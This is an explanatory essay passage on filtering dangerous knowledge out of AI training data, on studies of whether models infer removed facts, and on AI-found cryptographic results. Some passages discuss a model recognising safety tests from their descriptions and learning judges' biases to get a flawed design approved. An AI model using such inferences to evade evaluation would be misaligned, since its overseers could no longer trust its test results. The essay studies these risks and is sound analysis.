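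*Deep Ignorance* keeps or removes whole documents, but most unwanted knowledge is mixed in with text worth keeping. A newspaper report on a war may include two sentences on a disease spreading there. If the developer keeps the report, the model learns from those two sentences, but if the developer removes it, the model loses the rest of the report as well. To remove all the French from GPT-2's training data, OpenAI would have had to discard whole pages of good English.

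Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove models' knowledge of medicine without damaging their knowledge of biology, as a safe stand-in for removing a dangerous subject that is closely related to a useful one. In one variant, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. The other variant replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never sees the original. The blanks make the surrounding text harder to follow, but they prevent the model from learning about medicine by using the medical words to predict other words.

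The difficult part was deciding which tokens are medical. "Virus" can be a medical or a computing term, depending on the sentence. "Insert" is harmless by itself, but the whole phrase "insert the catheter" should be removed. Rathi and Radford began with an existing model and a tool that breaks its internal activity into features that people can describe in words. About 600 of these features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated one. They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier, which needed little enough compute to run over the whole training set.

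They then trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. When both methods reduced knowledge of medicine equally, removing tokens did less damage to knowledge of biology than removing documents. To compare the methods at different sizes, they used the amount of computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. Matching the largest model trained with medical tokens blanked out would take about 1/7,000 of the computation used to train that model. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models, which matters because the models that worry safety researchers are far larger than any of these.

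The gap between 7,000 and 30 overstates the practical difference because it measures how well a model predicts medical text, which the filter acts on directly. On questions from two sets of medical exams, the models scored near chance with either kind of filtering, although token filtering lowered some medical scores further. The difference was clearer in free-form answers, where models with token filtering wrote things like "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" and those with document filtering did better.

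Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology and had no measurable effect in other sciences or the humanities. The loss in biology is unsurprising, since a sentence about how the liver works belongs to both biology and medicine. More aggressive filters removed more medicine but also hurt performance in every other subject. Rathi and Radford found that bigger models partly make up for this, because they can learn the permitted subjects from the remaining text.

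A model that is ignorant of a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it, but may not be able to tell which part of the subject a question belongs to. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in other refusals. Apparently it had learned to tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. But the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. A developer who wanted to restrict the two separately could not rely on such a model to do so.

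### Web pages carry no markings

Officials who understand the material mark secret documents, but training data has no comparable markings. Meta trains its AI mostly on unlabelled data, and where labels exist they may record topic, sentiment or safety. The markings needed for filtering therefore have to be added afterwards, and because there is more text than people could ever read, in practice another model adds them.

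The classifiers used to filter training data make many mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives the *Deep Ignorance* classifier's recall as 98 per cent and its precision as 44 per cent. It catches 98 of every 100 documents on the target subject, but fewer than half of the documents it flags are on that subject. If a training set contained a million target documents, the classifier would flag about 2.2 million documents, including about 1.2 million harmless ones, and miss 20,000 target documents. O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from only slightly more specialist documents, 24,453.

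The effect of missed documents depends on how efficiently a model learns. Rathi and Radford added errors to their labels and found that even a small increase made filtering much less effective, though they could compensate by lowering the threshold and removing more documents. They also suggest that the benefit of scale may reverse at some point, if very capable models can master a subject from the few examples the filter misses. Their models were too small to settle this. Shilov and colleagues prefer a method that tries to confine the unwanted knowledge to a removable part of the weights, partly because it tolerates labeling errors better.

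It is also hard to define which text should be labelled harmful. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried six kinds of classifier at Anthropic to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best, when tested on examples written by a language model, was a large model given instructions on what counts as harmful. Running it on the whole training set was too expensive, so they used it to double-check a smaller classifier. With this extra check, filtering slightly increased the new model's dangerous knowledge instead of reducing it. Chen and colleagues think that real web pages differed too much from the invented examples, and that harm may be too subtle to specify in instructions.

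The smaller classifier worked better alone, reducing the score on a test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent with no significant loss on useful subjects. Random answers would score 25 per cent, so Chen and colleagues describe this as removing a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The unfiltered model had little advantage to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that know the subject well.

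Another limit applies to the most capable models. Rathi and Radford got their labels from models that understood the text far better than the ones they were training. A company that trains the most capable model in the world has no better model to label its training data. It can use last year's model, which will probably recognise a virology paper but may miss a page whose importance only a more capable reader would see.

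### Narrow and diffuse knowledge

Suppose someone comments under a recipe, "My mother-in-law asked for seconds. Eleven years, but I got there." A classifier would label this as cooking, but to predict the second sentence from the first, a model needs some idea of rivalry between in-laws, the wish for approval, and pride disguised as a joke. Training reinforces whatever in the weights represents these things because it improves prediction. The model therefore learns about human psychology from a comment that no reasonable official would think to mark as restricted.

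Nearly all human text carries information about human psychology. A complaint about a late bus shows what people resent and how they try to get redress, and programmers apologise to each other in code comments. A blocklist for biology could let through over nine tenths of the documents because most writers never use its terms, but one for human psychology would have to include words such as "want", "afraid" and "promise". A developer who removed every document it caught would have little left to train on. Token filtering would not help, because the knowledge is in how people arrange ordinary words.

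Narrow knowledge comes from a few documents that somebody can find, while diffuse knowledge comes a little at a time from almost everything. O'Brien and colleagues drew a similar distinction to explain why filtering had worked for them but disappointed others. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered out generally harmful text, such as toxic language. Even after safety training, their models sometimes resisted manipulative prompts less well than unfiltered ones. Maini and colleagues suggested that a model may have to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, which need no precise knowledge, but expect it not to be true of scientific facts, which are precise and come from few documents.

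They offer this as a hypothesis, and a human model does not fit either of their categories well. It is knowledge, like virology, but its sources are as scattered as those of rudeness. That makes it hard to filter, because a filter has to find the relevant documents or tokens before it can act on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does not contradict this when it concludes that filtering seems to work better for "broad domains of knowledge" than for narrower behaviours. A broad domain there means a whole technical subject, such as hazardous biology, and its documents are still a small and recognisable part of the web.

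Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal is therefore infeasible for any model that learns mainly from human text, but a more modest version may be feasible. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about a system that knows what persuades its judges, and some of that knowledge is narrow. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive or sabotage its developers. Rathi and Radford mention text on how developers evaluate models, including the traps they set and how they monitor a model's written reasoning. They expect their results to extend to such material but did not test this. A model filtered this way would still know that people are vain, hurried and easily flattered, but it would know less about the particular inspections it would face. Security officers try to keep the same kind of information from staff.

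### What developers have reported

Filtering for safety is now common among large developers. Rathi and Radford list OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among those that use some basic form of it, and Shilov and colleagues also name Anthropic. Most of what these companies publish about their filtering is brief.

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss, after filtering their pretraining data for harmful content. The filtering focused on hazardous biology and reused filters built for GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half, which is cruder than removing particular documents but does not depend on labelling them correctly. For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, OpenAI mentions "rigorous filtering" in its data processing.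 In September 2026, OpenAI also listed the make-up of the pretraining data among the things it had improved to align GPT-6 Astra.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes a smaller effort that removes duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from the pretraining data. It leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future training. Such a filter protects privacy and decency but would do little to keep a technical subject out of the weights.

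O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the companies' statements in 2025 and found none that explained precisely what a company had removed, how much, by what method and with what success. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies "are incredibly secretive". She attributed this to competition and worries about copyright. Secrecy can also be justified, because publishing a list of removed documents would give a reading list to the people the filter is meant to stop. O'Brien and colleagues themselves withheld the documents they had filtered out.

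Test scores give outsiders some idea of what a filter achieved. Meta says that pretraining data filtering, along with safety training and other safeguards, makes its model Muse Spark reliably refuse questions about biological and chemical weapons. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, lists the model's WMDP-Bio score as 88.4 per cent, against 88.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 90.1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Muse Spark could therefore still answer most of these questions after the filtering. Meta judged that without further safeguards the model would probably count as "high risk" in chemistry and biology, and relied on refusals and monitoring to reduce the risk.

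## Can a model work out what was removed from its training data?

A filter can remove every page that states a fact and still leave pages that contain clues to it. A developer might delete a laboratory manual but keep an equipment catalogue, a safety notice and a grant report that all concern the same work. If a model can infer the manual's method from these documents, deleting the manual does little to stop the model from learning it.

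Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning: drawing conclusions from facts that were in the training data but aren't in the context. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and telling it to answer immediately. The model answers Camilo José Cela. It presumably combined two facts, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year's prize, without writing out either of them. Evans acknowledges that researchers often can't be sure whether a model reasoned or remembered the answer, so they look for questions that nobody is likely to have asked before.

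A model that infers a secret from its training data without writing out its reasoning leaves no record for a security officer to read, whereas an analyst who works out a secret from open files usually leaves some trace, such as notes or a request for another document.

### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could recover a fact that a censor had removed from its training data. They used the identity of a city as a harmless stand-in for the secret. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of short statements giving the distance or compass direction between "City 50337" and some well-known city, such as Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but none of the statements included this fact.

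The researchers tried to rule out easier ways of identifying the hidden cities. Each city's code was a random number. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so the model could not just learn that City 50337 was next to Brussels. The researchers also added small errors to the distances so that none would match a figure the model had memorized during pretraining. They used 5,045 statements about each of five hidden cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), and repeated the procedure on ten copies of GPT-3.5 with different codes.

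The models then answered questions with none of the distances in the context. When asked which city a code stood for, they gave the right name 56 per cent of the time. When asked what people eat there, with dishes from neighbouring countries as alternatives, they put 57 per cent probability on the right dish. The training statements had never mentioned food or countries, and the models wrote out no reasoning before answering.

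Together, the distances contain enough information to locate the city, although each one alone fits many places. The distance to Sydney places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second circle, around Lima, crosses the first at two points, and a third distance determines which one is the city. Training rewards the model only for predicting distances, but its weights already represent Paris and its location, so linking the code to Paris is probably an easy way to predict them all.

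The researchers also put up to 200 of the statements into the context of an ordinary GPT-3.5, again without letting it write out any reasoning, and it essentially failed. They concluded that the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the city during training, rather than recalling the distances and calculating it when asked.

### Coins, functions and parities

The other four tasks hid different kinds of facts.

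| Task | What the training data contained | What the model had to state | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of biased coins | How biased each coin is | Low accuracy, but in 22 of 24 cases the model's answers showed whether its coin landed heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 coded rules, such as "add 14" | The rule itself | Right for most of the simple rules, weaker for rules that both multiply and add |
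| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two rules, with no code names | Which two of five rules produced the data | Poor, though better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even | Each hidden value | 80 per cent probability, on average, on the right value |

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both models. The researchers left out the functions task because fine-tuning GPT-4 on it cost too much. They got similar results on the parity task with Llama 3, an open model from Meta.

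The models did worst when they had to apply one learned rule to the output of another, beating the baseline by only 6 per cent. Results also varied from run to run and with the wording of the question. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make inferences complex enough to matter for safety. The study's training sets contained only relevant hints, whereas the hints left after real censoring would be scattered among trillions of words about other things. The researchers were not sure whether this would make inference harder or easier, since the variety of pretraining data might also help.

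### Recognising a chatbot from its description

Later researchers mostly looked for new kinds of inference instead of repeating the city task on newer models. In one experiment that Evans lists, researchers trained a model to choose risky financial options on data that never mentioned risk, and the model then described itself as risk-loving. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers trained a model only to give 19th-century bird names. The model began to act as if it came from that century on other subjects too.

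Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, worked in the opposite direction, from a chatbot's behaviour to its name. Abduction is inference to the best explanation, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it rained. The researchers used three fictitious chatbots, two of them from earlier work by Lukas Berglund and colleagues. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, and checked that none contained an example of the behaviour. Then they gave the model a conversation in which it appeared to have behaved like one of the three, and asked for its name.

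GPT-4o could often identify the chatbot as Pangolin after a conversation in German. It mostly failed to name the other two chatbots, and examples of Axolotl's vowels made it less likely to name Axolotl. The smaller model struggled with all three. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, which is easier because the examples showed the behaviour.

One success in three is modest, but the skill matters for the narrower filtering that Chen and colleagues suggested, which would remove papers on how to deceive an AI system's developers. If a description of a safety test stays in the training data, a model might later recognise the test from the way it looks, even if nobody names it.

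### When two known facts don't meet

Several experiments have found that models are bad at this kind of reasoning. In *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) taught models the birth years of invented people with names like BlissfulHarbor. They also taught the models that another person was born in the same year as BlissfulHarbor, then asked when that person was born. Llama 2 had learned both facts but got only 5 per cent of the answers right, the same as guessing among the 20 possible years. It got 100 per cent when both facts were in its context. Putting the two facts side by side in the training text made little difference.

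This was an old and fairly small model, but the difficulty persists. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models that could recall single facts about invented people with 97 per cent accuracy but could not say when somebody's closest friend was born. Adding text that combined facts about some of these people helped the models answer new questions about the same people, but never about people who had appeared only in single facts. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a standard model trained to predict every word, as language models are, answered almost no questions whose linking fact it had not already seen combined with another fact. They also designed models that explicitly passed the linking fact from one stage of processing to the next. Some did almost perfectly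 when trained to predict only the answers, but when trained on every word, their accuracy rose and then fell.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) offers a possible explanation for why GPT-3.5 could name the food of a city it knew only by distances. The models in that study failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one of the two was a natural fact from pretraining. In the food question, the link from the code to Paris was new, but GPT-3.5 had already learned the link from Paris to French food in pretraining. A model trained on filtered text would often be in a similar position, with a few weak hints about the missing subject and a lot of solid knowledge around it. The result with invented birth years is therefore somewhat less reassuring than it looks.

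Newer models also do better on natural facts. Evans recommends starting with a series of posts by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which he calls a notable update on the earlier work. In one, Greenblatt reports that recent models can combine two or even three facts without writing anything down. All of these experiments forbid written reasoning. A model that is allowed to write can first recall both birth years and then compare them, though Hu and colleagues found that their models often recalled the wrong relationship even after practice at this.

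A model can also infer something false. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same mechanism of associating concepts produces both sound and made-up inferences from new facts. When a model fills a gap left by filtering, the result may therefore be nonsense, and a user who doesn't know the subject could not tell.

### A hundred weak hints

Someone who screens documents one at a time, asking whether each gives away the secret, can let weak evidence through. Suppose a document is 1.1 times as likely to exist if some hypothesis is true as if it is false. A reader who sees it should multiply the odds of the hypothesis by 1.1. If the odds were 1 to 1,000, they become 1.1 to 1,000. The probability rises from about 0.10 to 0.11 per cent, and no sensible reviewer would withhold a document for that.

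With 100 such documents, all independent of each other, the reader multiplies by 1.1 a hundred times:

1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800

(1 / 1,000) × 13,800 ≈ 14

The odds are now about 14 to 1 in favour, a probability of 93 per cent. The hypothesis becomes more likely than not at the 73rd document, but that document is no more revealing than the first. Quist's rule that a secret compilation must contain at least one secret item therefore doesn't help here, because no single document stands out as the secret one.

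Removing documents helps if the developer can find them. With 50 of the 100 left, the odds are about 1 to 8.5. But a filter selects documents about the forbidden subject, and a document that provides such weak evidence may be about something else.

Independence is a strong assumption. It means that, for someone who already knows whether the hypothesis is true, reading one document doesn't help predict the contents of the next. But real documents are often copied from each other. If the 100 documents are ten original reports, each reprinted by ten newspapers, there are only ten pieces of evidence. The multiplier falls from 13,800 to about 2.6, and the odds stay near 1 to 385. Web training data contains many reprints, so counting documents can greatly exaggerate the strength of the evidence.

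Dependence between documents can also work against the censor. The fighter pilot's personnel record and the medical record each provide almost no evidence about whether the unit has a pilot who can't fly, but together they settle the question. Multiplying their separate weights would miss this, because the information is in the match between them.

The calculation shows what an ideal reader could conclude, but models are not ideal readers. The coins task is the closest test of whether they can combine evidence this weak. If a coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, each head favours that figure over 70 per cent by 8 to 7, and each tail favours 70 per cent by 3 to 2. On average, a flip favours the correct figure by only about 1.03 to 1. The researchers calculated that telling the two coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. Training still moved GPT-3.5's answers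 in the right direction nearly every time, and GPT-4's in all eight attempts.

In their 2026 post *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues reported a similar effect from facts placed in the context. They gave Llama 3.3 harmless biographical details that all fitted one notorious historical figure, and after about six of them the model identified itself as that person half the time. They suggest that evidence from training and evidence from the context add up on the same scale, the logarithm of the odds, where multiplying the odds by 1.1 means adding a small fixed amount. So far, this is a hypothesis that fits their curves.

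### A model that stops in 1930

A model trained only on old text allows a much bigger test than hidden cities and coins do, because nobody in 1930 could have written down what happened in 1940. If such a model gets later events or inventions right, it must have inferred them, or later text must have got into its training data.

In April 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine and colleagues, 2026) measures how well the model predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times. It reports the model's surprise in bits per byte, roughly the amount of information the model lacks about each character before seeing it. Surprise rose for events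 after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which describes another such model, puts talkie's average surprise at 1.14 bits per byte before its cutoff and 1.61 after it.

A rise like this is a poor measure of foresight because it can come from events that nobody foresaw or from names that nobody could have foreseen. Someone in 1930 who correctly expected a race into space would still have been surprised by the word "Sputnik".

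Talkie's reply to a question about a second world war was that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. But it also warned of trouble between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia, and both pairs were at war within 11 years. These warnings are less impressive than they sound because newspapers in 1930 reported concerns about the same rivalries. Much of talkie's training data was much older than its cutoff, and it predicted that steamships in 2026 would take ten days to reach New York from London, which is slower than the liners of 1930.

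Levine and colleagues propose testing whether a model could arrive at inventions and discoveries made after its training cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but they give no results. They did test whether models trained on old text could write Python, a programming language invented some sixty years after the 1930 cutoff, from a few examples in the context. With 100 tries at each problem, the models solved a few. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly with model size.

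### Roosevelt in the training data

Keeping later text out of the training data was difficult, even with a simple date as the cutoff. Libraries record the wrong year for some books, and old books can contain later additions, such as a 1960 preface to a 1925 novel or an editor's footnotes. The developers trained a classifier to find anachronisms, but an earlier version of talkie still named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed his New Deal laws, with some of the dates wrong. The released version contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

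AI tools were another source of modern facts and style. The best software for reading scanned pages is a language model, and it sometimes inserted modern facts into old books, so the developers used older, less capable software. They also used Claude models to grade talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, which they admit shaped its behaviour. After this training, one version wrote in numbered lists like those in a modern web article.

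Nobody could infer the names of Roosevelt's laws from text written before 1931, so that leak was easy to recognise. A discovery is harder to judge. If talkie described a working helicopter, it might have inferred the design from the work of Sikorsky's predecessors or learned it from one misdated encyclopedia, and the description would read much the same either way. The writer Gwern raised a subtler problem in an online discussion of such models, which is that people tend to preserve, print and scan the old documents that turned out to be on the right track. A collection of physics papers from before relativity therefore contains hindsight even if every date in it is correct.

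The easier alternative is to tell a modern model to pretend that it is 1930. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that this does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when the later events are only indirectly related to the question. The September paper still lists the 13-billion-weight version of talkie among the largest models of its kind, although talkie's developers had hoped to release a much bigger one by the summer.

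### Reinventing an algorithm

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, ran the most direct rediscovery test so far. Training a new model without a given algorithm would have cost too much, so they used unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. They applied it to 20 famous algorithms in three open models with 4 to 12 billion weights. One of the algorithms was Dijkstra's, which finds the shortest route through a network. They then gave each model programming problems that needed the unlearned algorithm. The model could run code, received feedback on failed attempts and had 128 attempts per algorithm.

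With no hints, the three models between them recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. The best model found a Dijkstra-style solution in 88 per cent of attempts. None of the models recovered Strassen's method for multiplying grids of numbers, which depends on a trick that is not obvious. Difficulty explained most of the pattern. On a Chinese programming site's difficulty scale, the models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms at the two easier levels and none of the six at the harder ones. When the researchers explained Strassen's method step by step in words, the best model programmed it successfully in 88 per cent of attempts, so it had kept the necessary skill.

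These figures probably overstate the models' ability to reinvent what was removed. Unlearning tends to hide knowledge imperfectly, so some "reinventions" may be memories, and Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the figures as an upper limit. In a separate test, they left the weights unchanged and only stopped models from writing an algorithm's name, and success still fell by 19 to 39 per cent. The problems also specified how fast a solution had to run, which revealed that a fast solution existed. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had the same advantage, because they knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

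However, these nine failures came from small models, with 12 billion weights or fewer. The leading systems of 2026 are far more capable and have proved theorems that no human had proved, so the failures give little reason to think that a leading model would fail too.

### From a planted fact to a missing field

So far, researchers have shown that models can infer small facts from concentrated hints. In nearly every success, the answer was something the model already had a concept for, such as Paris or "add 14". To recover a whole removed field, a model would have to work out concepts that no remaining page explains, and nobody has shown a model doing that. The small filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored near chance on the specialist biology that the filter had removed, so any hints left in their training data were not enough for them to recover it.

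Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind doubts that, in the hardest cases, language models could work out what was removed from their training data. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* describes his argument, which uses Einstein's general relativity as its example. Zahavy grants that models can find patterns, deduce consequences and choose among known explanations, so new theorems don't refute him. But he thinks they can't invent a kind of explanation for which no words exist yet. Physicists before Einstein had almost no data that contradicted Newton. The main exception was a tiny irregularity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers explained by an unseen planet. Zahavy expects that a system trained to reduce its errors would have done the same.

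A test on orbits supports the same conclusion. Researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a model to predict how planets move, then checked whether it had learned the law behind the motion. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* reports that the model could predict the motion but not explain it. Unlike GPT-3.5, which was trained on text about Paris before it was given any distances, a model trained only on orbits has no text about gravity to draw on.

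Einstein's example offers a censor only limited reassurance, because he had to go beyond everything that anyone had written. Recovering a missing field from filtered modern text is easier, because people who knew that field wrote much of what is left. They took its results for granted when they wrote catalogues, course titles and safety rules, so those texts contain traces of it. A collection of books from before 1931 contains no such traces of the helicopter industry, except where later text has leaked in. Tests on old text may therefore underestimate what a model could recover after filtering, even if the leaks are small.

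We can still only guess how much this matters in practice. A capable model could probably recover a single missing result in a field it otherwise knows well, since that is close to what GPT-3.5 did with Paris. It seems much less likely to recover the practical details of a laboratory science, which often depend on experiments that reading cannot replace.

### What a puzzle reveals about its author

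Removing all human text would not keep a system wholly ignorant of people because, as Kumar and Garrabrant noted, even an abstract task carries traces of whoever set it. Suppose a system has read no human text and only solves planning puzzles. The puzzles are small enough for people to check. The people who write them consider some solutions elegant, leave out cases they find boring, and make typical mistakes. One puzzle reveals very little about its author, but a training set may contain millions, and the system could learn more from the patterns across them.

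A model can infer even more from feedback. Suppose the engineers who judge its transit designs tend to approve the ones with tidy maps, regardless of how well the trains would run. No document records this preference, and the engineers may not be aware of it. If each verdict favours the hypothesis that they prefer tidy maps by 1.1 to 1, a hundred independent verdicts are enough to overcome odds of 1,000 to 1 against it. One group's verdicts are not fully independent, so the model might need several times as many, but training usually supplies them.

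The model that described itself as risk-loving had done something close to this. It learned a preference from a series of choices in which the preference was never named. It had also read about attitudes to risk in pretraining, so it could put the preference into words. A system trained on puzzles would have no word for vanity or haste, but it could still learn that tidy maps win approval, which would be enough to get a bad design past its judges.

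## How much can a model infer from what it is shown while working?

During training, a model sees clues in no useful order and cannot take notes. While working, it can compare documents, write out its reasoning, run programs and search the web, which makes it much easier to work out a secret. Retrieval systems like Raymond's control which documents a model sees, but their users may learn whatever the model can deduce from those documents. Several cases from 2026 help show whether models now infer things that people can't, or the same things at a lower cost.

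### The NSA's unexplained numbers

Computers use equations called elliptic curves to make and check digital signatures, for example when a browser confirms that a website is genuine. They have to agree on which curves to use, and in 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set. Ten of the curves came with a seed, a string of 40 characters that looks random. A program puts the seed through a hash function, which scrambles it irreversibly, and uses the output to define the curve. This prevents anyone from picking a weak curve first and then finding a seed to fit it, but someone could still have tried many seeds until one produced a weak curve. The seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Most researchers trusted the curves anyway,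 but rumours of a backdoor persisted.

The best lead came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who supplied the seeds. He said he had hashed a joking sentence, something like "Jerry deserves a raise", and had lost the exact words when he changed computers. He tried similar phrases, but none matched. In 2018 the researcher Steve Weis requested the records. According to Inc. Russia, NIST replied that it had no documentation and the NSA stopped answering. In 2023, after Solinas had died, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the original wording in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, but nobody claimed the money for three years. He appealed especially to password crackers, because they are used to guessing phrases.

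In October 2026 an Anthropic employee asked one of the company's internal models to find out how the NSA had made the seeds, without giving it a hint. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), the model first set aside the story of the sentence. It assumed that the original programmer had used an ordinary 1990s random number generator, and wrote a program that compared 34 combinations of generators and published values.

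Each seed consists of five blocks of 32 binary digits. One combination stood out because every block began with a zero in four of the ten seeds. Numbers from lrand48, a random number generator in the standard libraries of the C programming language, always begin with a zero. A random seed would show this pattern with a probability of 1 in 32, so at least four out of ten would show it about once in 5,810 times. But the model had tried 34 combinations, which raises the chance of some coincidence of this size to roughly 1 in 170, so at this stage it had a strong clue but no proof.

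The five curves in Valsorda's bounty were harder, because the NSA's program had kept only eight binary digits of each number the generator produced. The model used a known technique to reconstruct the generator's internal state from these digits, then ran the generator backwards to find its starting number. It recovered ten starting numbers across all the seeds, and each was a computer clock reading from between May 1997 and April 1998. A random starting number would fall in that period less than once in a hundred times. The seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate from a program that somebody had started on 16 August 1997. The whole search took less than half an hour.

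Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the result by reimplementing the procedure, and calculated how much room it left for a backdoor. If the NSA could have started the program at any of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years, and taken any of the first 16 usable candidates, it could have chosen among about a billion seeds. The backdoor scheme that had worried people most needed about 10²¹ seeds to choose from.

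The case is weaker evidence about guarded secrets than it first appears. The seeds had been public for 26 years, and anyone with a theory about them could test it. The NSA may also have lost the explanation instead of guarding it. In the account Anthropic quotes, a colleague named Bob Reiter wrote the code, and he didn't remember the details either. Some parts remain unexplained, including the seed of a curve called B-163. About half of the valid candidates, including an earlier one for P-256, never appeared in the standard, and Valsorda found no good reason for the omissions. Outsiders also don't know how many other old puzzles Anthropic's models have failed to solve.

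People could have found the solution themselves, since the generator is described in the manuals and the reconstruction technique dates from 1982. The story of the joking sentence probably held them back. It came from the best possible witness, although Valsorda had warned in 2023 that second-hand recollections could be wrong. A person who ignored the story might have spent days on a theory that looked unpromising, while a wrong guess took the model a few minutes.

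### A discovery that two companies made separately

The seeds were only of historical interest by the time the model explained them. Other results are dangerous, and the people who find them want to keep them secret. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. The attacks didn't affect any system in use, and the company published them.

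The next findings did concern cryptography in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that tests of their unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in part of the cryptography that internet security relies on. Each company had made its discovery independently. The weaknesses are mathematical, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected.

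These precautions resemble a compartment but protect the secret less well. The owner of GRANITE could assume that anyone who knew its contents had got them, directly or indirectly, from someone on the authorization list. But a capable model could work out these weaknesses from the mathematics, so someone who knows about them may have had no contact with either company. Investigators therefore can't treat an attack that appears elsewhere as evidence of a leak.

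In the statement, the companies point out that there are also research labs outside the US. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies have an interest in continuing this research, but their own experience supports the argument, because if one had withheld its result, that would not have stopped the other. However, they don't say whether they found the same weaknesses. Both also used models that were unavailable to outsiders, so a group with weaker models might need much longer.

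Secrecy can therefore still gain time. The companies are using that time to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. To persuade everyone else to hurry, they had to announce that the weaknesses exist, which gives an adversary the same kind of head start that the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had. A model that has never seen the findings might also rediscover them for a customer, so both companies are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop such attacks.

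### A task scattered through a novel

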